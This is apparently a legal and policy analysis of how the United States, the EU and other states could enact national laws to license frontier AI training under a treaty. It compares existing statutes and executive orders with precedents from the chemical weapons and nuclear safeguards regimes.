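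The Court left *Missouri v. Holland* standing, and a 100,000-chip training run is hardly a local matter. A challenge based on *Bond* would be more plausible against the smallest projects the MIRI draft covers, such as a university that would need approval because it has 16 chips. Congress could reduce that risk by stating in the statute exactly which small projects it covers and why the treaty requires covering them.

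Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat votes in favour.

| Step | House | Senate | President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a treaty | No vote | 67 votes, including 11 Republicans | Must submit and ratify it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 218 votes | 51 votes, but usually 60 to end debate, including 4 Republicans | Must make the agreement and sign the law |
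| Implementing statute | 218 votes | The same | Must sign it |
| Statute passed over a veto | 290 votes, including 31 Republicans | 67 votes, including 11 Republicans | Cannot block it |

Congress could therefore pass a domestic licensing law against the president's wishes, if it had the votes, but it could not make him join a treaty. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter rules, doubts that a supermajority supports them and thinks it would take another shocking incident to create one. He suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Congress passed the chemical weapons statute in a similar way in 1998, as part of a huge spending bill.

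### The administration's orders and the September accord

Federal policy has so far opposed strict state AI laws without putting a binding federal rule in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and creates a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the Commerce Department finds "onerous" can lose some federal broadband money.

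The order does not itself cancel any state law, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. But a lawsuit can suspend enforcement of one. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's case against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) reports. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on a request to block the law.

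That law does not concern frontier safety. The December order comes closer to SB 53 and the RAISE Act when it directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The United States could hardly assure other governments that California was carrying out US treaty duties while federal lawyers had instructions to challenge laws of this kind.

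One exception in the order would help carry out a treaty. The president's advisers must draft a federal law to override conflicting state laws, but the draft must not override lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state register of chip clusters might therefore survive, though Congress could ignore the draft.

In the spring of 2026, the administration considered a stricter approach to AI models. CSIS recounts that after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of a process for releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe". According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the president nearly signed an order in May but withdrew it over fears for American competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from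 90 days to 30.

That version is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created the voluntary testing programme described above. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. A model that is dangerous for reasons unrelated to hacking might never qualify.

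Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Officials therefore could not turn the testing programme into a licence required by a treaty. But the clause limits only that section of the order, so it would not prevent a licensing statute.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement for the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and an outside auditor. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading companies, which may be the accord itself or a companion document.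 Such a promise could improve safety at the companies that keep it, but it does not make unlicensed training unlawful for them or for anyone else.

### The bills before Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) helps show how far a mainstream federal bill would go. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would extend New York's registration rule to the whole country and raise the penalty tenfold, to $10,000 a day. But developers would file the same corporate details, and officials would again have no grounds for refusing a complete statement. The bill would license the organisations that assess the largest developers, but not the developers themselves.

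A developer would count as large if it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Developer B in the earlier example would probably escape coverage again, this time because its run cost only about $110 million.

The bill's emergency power over development and internal use is much stronger. The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order without notice if the danger left no time for it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. These penalties would suit a licensing law well.

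Two other provisions would make a treaty harder to carry out. Officials could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it, whereas a treaty body might need a reduction at short notice. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law authorised the restriction and expressly mentioned the section. A treaty licence is arguably different, because officials would stop a run for lack of a licence, without having to find an imminent danger. The licensing statute should still mention the section, to spare the authority a lawsuit.

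As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would leave state laws in force where they are more protective. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that most Democratic proposals will likewise treat federal rules as a minimum.

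A federal minimum is enough for a treaty as long as it includes the licence. The United States would still be in compliance if California demanded more. The argument for one federal rule is stronger for catastrophic risk than for most AI policy. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes broad preemption but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

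Other bills come closer to a prohibition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed, according to Crowell & Moring. That would reverse the present rule, under which companies may train AI systems unless an official stops them. But the ban depends partly on what a system can do, such as accelerate AI research, so officials would still need a compute threshold or a similar test to decide which training runs to block before they start.

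National Law Review notes that Democrats disagree about licensing, and that one proposal would give AI companies federal charters like those of banks. A regulator can refuse a bank charter, so a similar AI charter could amount to a licence for the company, but a treaty might require permission for each training run.

### Export control as an existing licence

The Commerce Department has a licensing power that affects frontier AI. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require permission to export listed goods, software and technology, and can refuse that permission. Exporting without a required licence is unlawful, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. This power therefore has all the features of a licence set out earlier.

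The department used it in the June 2026 order to Anthropic described earlier, which covered the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company cut off all users on 12 June because it could not check their nationality in real time, so in practice an export rule shut down a domestic service for two weeks. On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American organisations and agencies. The government lifted the restrictions four days later, though non-American organisations still could not use Mythos, according to Slaughter and May.

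That does not mean it could shut down domestic training. If the company in the earlier timeline buys its 100,000 chips in the United States, trains in Texas and keeps the weights there, it exports nothing. Export law could restrict such a run most through its rules on employees. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, although permanent residents and refugees are exempt. The department could therefore put training methods on its control list and make the company apply for licences for many of its engineers. But a company knows the nationality of its staff, unlike that of its users, so it could reassign the engineers who needed licences and continue training.

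The same law lets the department control some activities of Americans themselves, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction or supporting foreign military intelligence. A government lawyer might argue that the weapons provision covers frontier training, but a court would probably want clearer language from Congress before accepting a national AI licensing system on that basis.

Export control could still support a domestic licence by stopping companies from moving abroad to avoid it. In January 2025 the department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It announced in May that it would rescind the rule, but the rule shows that officials can base a licence requirement on training compute. A treaty state could combine such a rule with the controls on chips and remote computing.

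Other parties might also want to know how the Commerce Department handles its current licences. Lau and colleagues report that records released by a House committee chairman in November 2026 show the department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. They also report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a suspected smuggler until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. If the same officials licensed training, the treaty would need to let outsiders check their decisions.

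### Who would sign for Europe

Most AI law in Europe is made by the EU, but its member states control their own armed forces. The EU can make treaties only within the powers its members have given it. Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU alone may conclude an agreement that could "affect common rules or alter their scope". The Court of Justice laid down this principle in 1971, in a case about the working conditions of lorry crews. Once the EU has legislated on a subject, its members may not make their own agreements that interfere with that legislation. Where the power is shared and the EU has not yet legislated, members can usually still act. If an agreement includes matters that belong to the members, both they and the EU normally join it, which makes it a "mixed agreement".

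The Council of Europe's AI convention is the obvious precedent, though a slightly misleading one. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with 46 member countries. The EU signed the convention in September 2024 without separate signatures from its members, and planned to carry it out through the AI Act. This worked partly because the convention excludes national defence and most research on systems that nobody can yet use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

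A licensing treaty would cover some matters that the EU controls and others that its members control. The EU would probably have exclusive power over models bound for the European market, because a licence would change the AI Act's system, in which developers notify the Commission and carry on with their work. Power over chip registers, and over models that companies train in Europe only for use elsewhere, seems to be shared. Military and intelligence projects belong to the members, since Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU could not make promises about a training run at the French defence ministry, for example, so France would have to join the treaty as well.

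Mixed agreements are slow because every member state ratifies under its own constitution. The EU and Canada signed a trade agreement in 2016, and several national parliaments had still not approved it years later, although most of it applied provisionally. Provisional application would suit the civilian part of an AI treaty, but the military part would have to wait for every member state to ratify, and other parties might refuse to limit their own military projects until then.

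The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a precedent for dividing the work between the EU and its member states. Euratom, the European nuclear community that shares the EU's institutions, joined it alongside the member states. In 2002 the Court of Justice held that Euratom had no power to license reactors itself, but could pass laws creating a licensing system that the member states had to apply. The EU could likewise set the criteria for training runs in an EU law and let national authorities issue the permits. Alternatively, it could let the AI Office, which already supervises the developers, issue civilian permits and leave military ones to each state.

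If the treaty admitted only states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, an EU member state could be responsible for duties it lacked the power to carry out. Suppose Ireland joined, and a company trained a model in Dublin for the European market without a licence. The other parties would hold Ireland responsible. But the Commission has the exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and according to its opening recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. Ireland might therefore be unable to pass the licensing law it needed until the EU changed the Act, and would be in breach of the treaty in the meantime.

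A treaty that both states and the EU can join could avoid this by borrowing from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An international organisation that joins that convention must declare which powers its members have transferred to it. Any party may then ask the organisation or its members who is responsible for a particular matter. If they do not reply within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they are all liable.

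## States that have no frontier AI statute

Most governments that joined a licensing treaty would start without a frontier AI law. Some, like the United Kingdom and Japan, have developers or official model testers but no binding rules for them. The Gulf states, India and Malaysia host or plan very large data centres. Most countries have none of these, though a company could still train a model there.

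### The United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom has much of the expertise that a licensing office would need, but few of the legal powers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models before release with their developers' agreement. No statute requires a company to hand over a model, declare a training run or wait for the institute's findings. In July 2024 a new government said it would seek legislation to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law.

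Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor who wants more than a quarter of a company doing specified kinds of AI work must first get the government's approval, or the deal is void. But the company can train any model, whoever owns it. British drafters have written a similar licensing law before, the Chemical Weapons Act, which requires licences for the most dangerous chemicals.

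Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. The law sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and calls for a national plan. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases of harm and give guidance. The law would contribute almost nothing to a licensing system because it has no penalties and doesn't require companies to notify the government or get permission.

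Japan's AI law doesn't show that the country is unable to license AI development. In March 1995, a cult released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Japan promulgated its chemical weapons law 16 days later, with a permit system for the most dangerous substances, two years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. However, a treaty should not depend on a disaster to make its members legislate quickly.

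### South Korea's rules for high-compute models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is partly industrial policy like Japan's law, but it also places specific duties on companies that provide AI, according to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm. Asia News Network reported that officials described the act's safety rules for frontier models as a world first. The EU's rules had already applied for five months, so South Korea's could be the first only among individual countries.

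The rules cover models that meet the three tests described earlier, including training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP. According to Cooley, operators may have to set up a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report these measures to the science ministry. Other duties, such as human oversight, apply to "high-impact" uses of AI whatever the model's size.

The ministry's powers are the strongest part of the act. It can demand data, investigate on site, order a company to correct a breach and suspend a service that it considers a safety threat, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. Officials in California and New York have no comparable powers under their AI laws. But the power to suspend a service does not clearly extend to stopping a training run, and the act does not require developers to announce a run in advance or wait for permission. The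 International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launch, but this is the US government's advice to exporters and doesn't describe a Korean approval procedure.

The Korean act also has gaps. It applies to foreign companies whose work affects Korean users, but it defines a developer as someone who develops and provides AI, so a laboratory that kept its model to itself could argue that the act did not cover it. The act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and its article on frontier safety has no clause about sharing reports with other governments.

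The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $55 million, so the fine would add roughly 0.04% to that cost. Companies do not yet face this fine. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily. AlgeriaTech gives 22 January 2027 as the end of the suspension.

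South Korea would therefore have to add advance notice, permission to train, serious penalties and a clause on reporting abroad. It would still need less new law than Britain or Japan, because it already has a responsible ministry, investigators with legal powers and a compute threshold that the government can change by decree.

### Countries that host the chips

The United Arab Emirates has published a non-binding charter on AI but has no statute on frontier models. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. That first stage could power more than 100,000 H100 chips, enough for the hypothetical training run in the earlier timeline.

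The United States has the strictest control over such sites. In November 2025 its Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. The US could add a condition about licensing training runs. But the treaty would make the Emirates and Saudi Arabia responsible for runs on their territory, and they could not carry out that duty with permits that another government writes and can withdraw.

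A draft law that Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator published in April 2025 would let a foreign government run a data centre in the kingdom under that government's own law. If a company trained a model there without a licence, Saudi Arabia could say that its law did not apply, and the foreign government could say that the site was not on its territory. A treaty could prevent this by making each state responsible for every site on its territory, whatever it has agreed with the operator, and for sites it controls elsewhere.

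India briefly had something like a licensing requirement for AI models. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. The advisory's legal force was doubtful from the start. After protests from the industry, the ministry issued a new version on 15 March that dropped the permission requirement and asked for warning labels. In November 2025 the ministry published governance guidelines in which it saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage.

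Malaysia has become one of Asia's main sites for new data centres. Its 2024 AI guidelines are voluntary, but it requires permits for some chip exports. Since July 2025, anyone who exports or reships advanced American AI chips from Malaysia has needed a trade permit and has had to tell the authorities at least 30 days ahead. The rule is meant to stop smuggling and does not apply to chips that stay in Malaysia, including those used to train AI there.

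### How training reaches a country without developers

A developer does not need to be in the same country as its chips. A government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon 180B, an open-weight model it released in 2023, on chips rented from Amazon. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the formula given earlier its training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the limit in the MIRI draft.

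A company can also build a large cluster faster than a state can pass a law. Elon Musk's AI company said it built its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in 122 days. A small state with cheap electricity and no AI statute could go from having nothing to declare to hosting one of the world's largest clusters within a parliamentary year. It would have no legal means of stopping the first training run but would still be responsible for it under the treaty.

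Countries without developers could still use access to their customers as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that states such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa admit AI products to their combined markets only after mandatory testing and independent audits. That could put pressure on American and Chinese developers even before a treaty existed. But the requirements would take effect when a company wanted to sell a model, so, like most of the laws discussed above, they would not regulate training.

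### What happened under earlier treaties

States have been slow to pass the laws that weapons treaties require. The best figures concern the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 166 of them had reported some implementing legislation by 31 July 2025, and 130 (67% of all parties) had laws covering all the "initial measures", the minimum for a state with no chemical weapons and no plant to declare. The other 27 parties had reported no legislation, 28 years after the convention took effect.

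The table gives the number of parties that reported having each measure in full.

| Measure in national law | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any implementing legislation | 142 | 166 |
| All the initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Licensing of plants that make the most dangerous chemicals | 93 | 114 |
| Access for inspectors | 95 | 118 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 |

Twenty-three more states had complete initial measures in 2025 than in 2013, or about two a year. At that rate the remaining 63 would need another 33 years. The figures may also be too favourable, because states report on themselves and the OPCW has found discrepancies in their reports. The OPCW had earlier counted only 88 parties with full measures, using criteria it later abandoned as obsolete.

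Setting up an office is much easier than passing a law. All parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention except Somalia have designated a National Authority, but 27 states have no legislation. Of these, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft, although some drafts had been stuck for years. Only nine of the 27 answered its 2025 request for an update. States blamed small staffs, high turnover and poor record keeping, and in some countries ministries do not tell the National Authority about the new laws they make.

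The slow progress has probably done less damage than the totals suggest, because few states have much to regulate. OPCW (2026) lists only 24 parties that expected activities in 2026 at facilities for the most dangerous chemicals, so many of the states without a law may have no such facility to license. A treaty on AI could not rely on this, since companies can ship chips to a new country or rent them there far more easily than they can build a chemical plant.

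Slow updates to national law are the greater worry for compute thresholds. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added new nerve agents to its strictest list, and the change bound all of them from 7 June 2020. Five years later it had taken effect in the national law of only 82 states, or 43%. A law that refers to the convention's list can pick up a change automatically, but one that reprints the list has to be amended. If an AI treaty lowered its compute threshold and national laws had copied the old number, many states could still be permitting banned runs years later.

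#### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council tried a faster method in 2004, when it adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state, whether or not it has joined the weapons treaties, to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorists. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (de Vries, 2023) found a clear increase over the following 18 years in laws making biological weapons a crime. The Biological Weapons Convention had already been in force since 1975, so the resolution may well have helped, although the timing alone does not prove it.

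States have not yet fully implemented the resolution. The Council's 1540 Committee monitors compliance and completed a comprehensive review in 2022. Reporting on the review in March 2023, the committee's chair said that full implementation "remains a long-term task" and pointed to the complexity of applying the resolution across different obligations, weapons and regions. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to 30 November 2032, more than 28 years after the resolution, according to WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal 'shows Security Council flexibility'* (2022).

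In principle the UN Security Council could order all states, including those that stayed out of a treaty, to ban unlicensed AI training. Any of its five permanent members could veto the order, and the record of Resolution 1540 suggests that many states would still take decades to write adequate laws.

#### The small quantities protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest experience of giving small states lighter duties. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept IAEA safeguards, reports and inspections designed to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In 1974 the agency standardised a "small quantities protocol" for states with little or no nuclear material. The limits included one kilogram of plutonium and similar material, and ten tonnes of natural uranium.

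The protocol suspended most reporting and all inspections. According to *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022), it even suspended the initial report on what material a state had. The agency therefore could not check whether a state qualified, and granted the protocol unless it had information that the state did not.

In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness. A revised protocol restored the initial report and the right to inspect, and is not open to a state that has or plans a nuclear facility. But the IAEA had to agree the change with each state separately. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 86 states had the revised text on 30 June 2025 and 13 still had the original. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether those 13 are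 complying. In June 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urgently called on the remaining states to update or give up their protocols, and the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, Vienna, made a similar appeal.

Saudi Arabia illustrates the danger. It kept the original protocol for years while building its first research reactor, and gave it up only in 2024, according to the IAEA. Its case was public, and inspectors now have normal access, but a state that built up its nuclear programme secretly under the original protocol would not have faced routine inspections.

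### What a state with little to regulate could enact

The OPCW's initial measures are a good starting point for a short AI statute. They include definitions, controls on the listed chemicals with reports on transfers, prohibitions, penalties, application to the state's nationals abroad, a power to make regulations, and a National Authority. An AI version could forbid anyone to train a model above the treaty's threshold without a licence, name an existing office as the authority, and require owners of large clusters to register with it. A state with no likely applicants would not need a staff of model evaluators, because it could comply with a duty to forbid unlicensed training by refusing every run above the threshold until it had evaluators.

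The treaty body could publish a model law so that each ministry does not have to start from scratch, but one text will not suit every legal system. The OPCW found that some countries cannot include all the Chemical Weapons Convention's definitions because of their drafting style, or because they put weapons offences in a general penal code. The model law would need a version for those countries as well as a free-standing act. Both versions should refer to the treaty's current threshold instead of stating a fixed number.

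Small states could also share an authority. Under the 1944 convention on civil aviation, a UN agency sets common standards and national regulators enforce them. Regroup Playbook recommends the same division of work for AI. Six Caribbean states, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, have pooled their aviation regulators in one organisation. A regional office could likewise decide AI licence applications for several countries, as long as each country's law made its decisions binding.

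*Nil declarations.* A state with no large clusters would declare every year that it had none. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each party to declare whether it has chemical weapons, even if it has none. A nil declaration is useful because a false one is itself a breach, and other states can challenge it without first proving that anyone trained a dangerous model. But a government that has never asked who owns AI chips can only guess whether it has large clusters. The treaty should require it to check imports and large electricity connections before it signs the declaration.

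The declaration also needs a numerical limit, like the kilogram limit in the nuclear protocol. At the speed used in the earlier timeline, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so about 325 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time, and 80 could do it in a year. If the treaty's threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a 90-day run would take about 32,500 chips. A state could qualify for lighter duties only while the combined total for all clusters on its territory stayed well below the relevant number. This would be hard to verify for the lowest threshold, because intelligence services may not notice a few hundred chips.

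*Existing permits.* Governments already control some of what a large training run needs. India introduced import authorisations for computer servers in November 2023, Malaysia has chip permits, and data centres almost everywhere need planning permission and a grid connection. A ministry could often use these to require the owner of a new data centre to register its chips and admit inspectors, without waiting for a statute. But the conditions would bind only the owner, so a customer who rented the chips might have broken no law. Existing permits are a reasonable stopgap for a year or two, but they can't replace the prohibition.

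Some treaties let poorer countries apply the main rules later. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out certain chemicals. That made sense because ozone damage builds up gradually, but one dangerous training run during a ten-year delay could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. South Korea's approach of applying the duties at once and postponing the fines suits AI better, although an AI treaty should postpone fines only for late paperwork, not for unlicensed training. The state could begin full licensing procedures when somebody applied to build a large data centre, which would give it several months to prepare.

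Technical help costs little compared with any of this. In the year to July 2025 the OPCW reviewed draft laws, ran two sessions of a forum where officials looked for gaps in their own legislation, and discussed five new partnerships between National Authorities. It also invited four senior decision makers from one country and advised the delegation on how to argue for that country's bill. The IAEA runs a similar programme, COMPASS, which Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined in 2024. Such help has not closed the gap in chemical weapons laws, partly because some parliaments have other priorities, which legal advice can do little to change.

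### Whether lighter duties would create havens

The case for lighter duties is that heavy ones would achieve little in most states and might keep some of them out of the treaty. Papua New Guinea has no frontier developer, and the OPCW had no record that the country had begun drafting a chemical weapons law. If joining an AI treaty meant hiring model evaluators and filing reports every 90 days, its government might reasonably decline. A state outside the treaty would owe the other parties no declarations or inspections, which is worse than a member with simple duties.

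The objection to giving these states lighter duties is that companies would look for the country with the lightest rules and train there. The history of the small quantities protocol partly supports this objection, since the International Atomic Energy Agency gave up its means of checking which states qualified and then spent 20 years trying to get them back. The problem is worse for AI because a company can bring in chips within months. A government short of money might also welcome a large data centre and be slow to report that it no longer qualified for the lighter duties.

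Each argument is right about some of the duties. A state with no clusters can safely do without a large licensing staff and detailed quarterly reports, but it still needs the ban on unlicensed training, the registration of chips and access for inspectors, because these would reveal or stop a company that moved there. The revised nuclear protocol divides duties roughly this way. An AI treaty should do so from the beginning, and its exemptions should expire automatically when a state approves a large cluster, so that nobody has to negotiate their removal.

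Other parties can also make a haven less useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad, and 132 have reported doing so fully. That duty covers only natural persons, so an AI treaty would need to extend it to companies and the subsidiaries they control. The convention also restricts the sale of listed chemicals to states that have not joined. A similar rule for AI chips would affect a country that makes none of its own more than any fine would. The treaty could apply this rule to members that had not passed the basic prohibition by an agreed date.

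## Amending existing laws or writing a licensing statute

The table lists answers to the six questions for the laws of the EU, California, New York, Illinois and China, and none is a plain yes.

| Question | EU | California | New York | Illinois | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover everyone who trains a frontier model? | Partly: models meant for the EU market | Partly: most duties need revenue above $500 million | Partly: same revenue test | Partly: same revenue test | Partly: only services for the public |
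| Does the authority know before training? | Partly: on the Commission's reading of the Act | No | Partly: it knows the company, not the run | Partly: it knows the company, not the run | No: companies file before release |
| Is permission to train needed? | No: notice is enough | No | No: officials cannot refuse a complete statement | No: same rule as New York | No: only public release waits, in practice |
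| Can the authority inspect? | Partly: models, but perhaps not data centres | No | No | Partly: through private auditors, from 2028 | Partly: public services |
| Can it stop the work and punish? | Partly: it can stop sales and fine, but perhaps not stop training | Partly: fines only | Partly: fines, and perhaps an injunction | Partly: fines, and perhaps an injunction | Partly: it can suspend services, not training |
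| May it report abroad? | Partly: to foreign regulators that promise secrecy | No: only state and federal recipients | Partly: to "other governmental entities" | No: only state and federal recipients | No: no clause allows it |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is known for its audits, but it also copies New York's register. Large developers must join the register from 1 January 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor from a year later. The auditor gets the unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Officials have a right only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

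New York's clause on sharing is looser than California's. It lets the office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. An official could read that phrase to include a foreign ministry, but a court might well limit it to American bodies. Reading it to include a treaty organisation would be even harder.

### The argument that present laws are enough

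A government that wanted to join a treaty without passing new laws could argue as follows.

1. A treaty leaves the means of carrying it out to each party.
2. Present laws already show authorities who is developing what.
3. Authorities can already stop dangerous conduct.
4. So the other parties only need to recognise those laws as sufficient.

Governments have successfully argued that existing law is enough to carry out a treaty. In November 2013 the United States became the first country to join the Minamata Convention on mercury. It passed no new statute because the State Department judged that existing laws, including a 2008 law banning most mercury exports, were sufficient. The EU compared its laws with the same convention, found gaps, and passed a regulation in 2017 to fill them.

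Whether the argument works for AI depends on the treaty's wording, which might require each party to keep "effective control" over frontier development or to forbid it without a licence.

A treaty with an effective-control clause mostly leaves each party to choose how it complies. The Law of the Sea Convention, for example, requires a state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over ships that fly its flag, and states do this with very different laws. But the word "effective" also gives other parties reason to look beyond a state's statute to what happens on its ships.

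A treaty clause that requires licensing leaves a state no choice of method, but the state can sometimes issue the licences under an existing law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities in space. When a Texas company launched the first privately funded American rocket to reach space in 1982, the United States had no law on launch licences. The State Department treated the rocket as an arms export and made the company get an export licence. This worked because the arms export law already let officials refuse permission and made it a crime to go ahead without it. None of the five laws in the table both lets officials refuse permission for AI training and makes it a crime to train without permission.

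*Knowledge.* The second premise is only half true. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have registered, but officials there will not know what those companies are training. CSIS had to rely on estimates by Epoch AI to work out which developers the thresholds cover, which a government in effective control would not need to do. By May 2026, those estimates showed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the main duties in the state laws would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That is almost certainly an undercount, since several leading companies do not publish their training compute.

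This premise matters less under a licence clause, because companies would supply the information in their applications. Officials would still need a way to find companies that had not applied.

Authorities can already stop some AI systems from operating. American export controls took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, and Chinese officials can suspend a chatbot. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that export controls and tests before release fall far short of what the threat from uncontrollable AI requires. A more basic limit is that export controls and these tests apply only to models that have already been trained.

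An official who must show danger before acting also depends on someone having tested for it. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for capabilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism. Under a licensing statute, the developer must instead show that its system is safe, and the official refuses the licence if nobody has tested.

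The argument that existing laws are sufficient therefore depends on the treaty using the weaker wording, and even then it works for only some of the parties. Under a licence clause, it fails for the EU, China and the United States. Under the weaker wording, the EU could make a reasonable case for models intended for its own market. China could cite its practice on public chatbots, but would have little to cite on training. The United States would have the weakest case, because its export controls do not cover a company that trains models domestically and does not export them.

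### Three routes

Under recognition, the treaty body or the other parties would list existing laws as equivalent to what the treaty requires. American states already recognise other governments' rules in a small way, and Illinois has gone furthest. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state's emergency management agency must name any federal rules that match the state's on incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits, so a federal licensing law without an audit requirement would not qualify. A developer that follows the named rules counts as complying with the whole Illinois act, whereas similar clauses in California and New York cover only incident reports.

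A different Illinois bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, would have let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by European safety requirements. These are the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for the Code of Practice.

Clauses like these save a company from doing the same work twice, but they cannot create a duty that neither law contains. A company that files both a European notice and a New York disclosure statement has still not obtained a licence.

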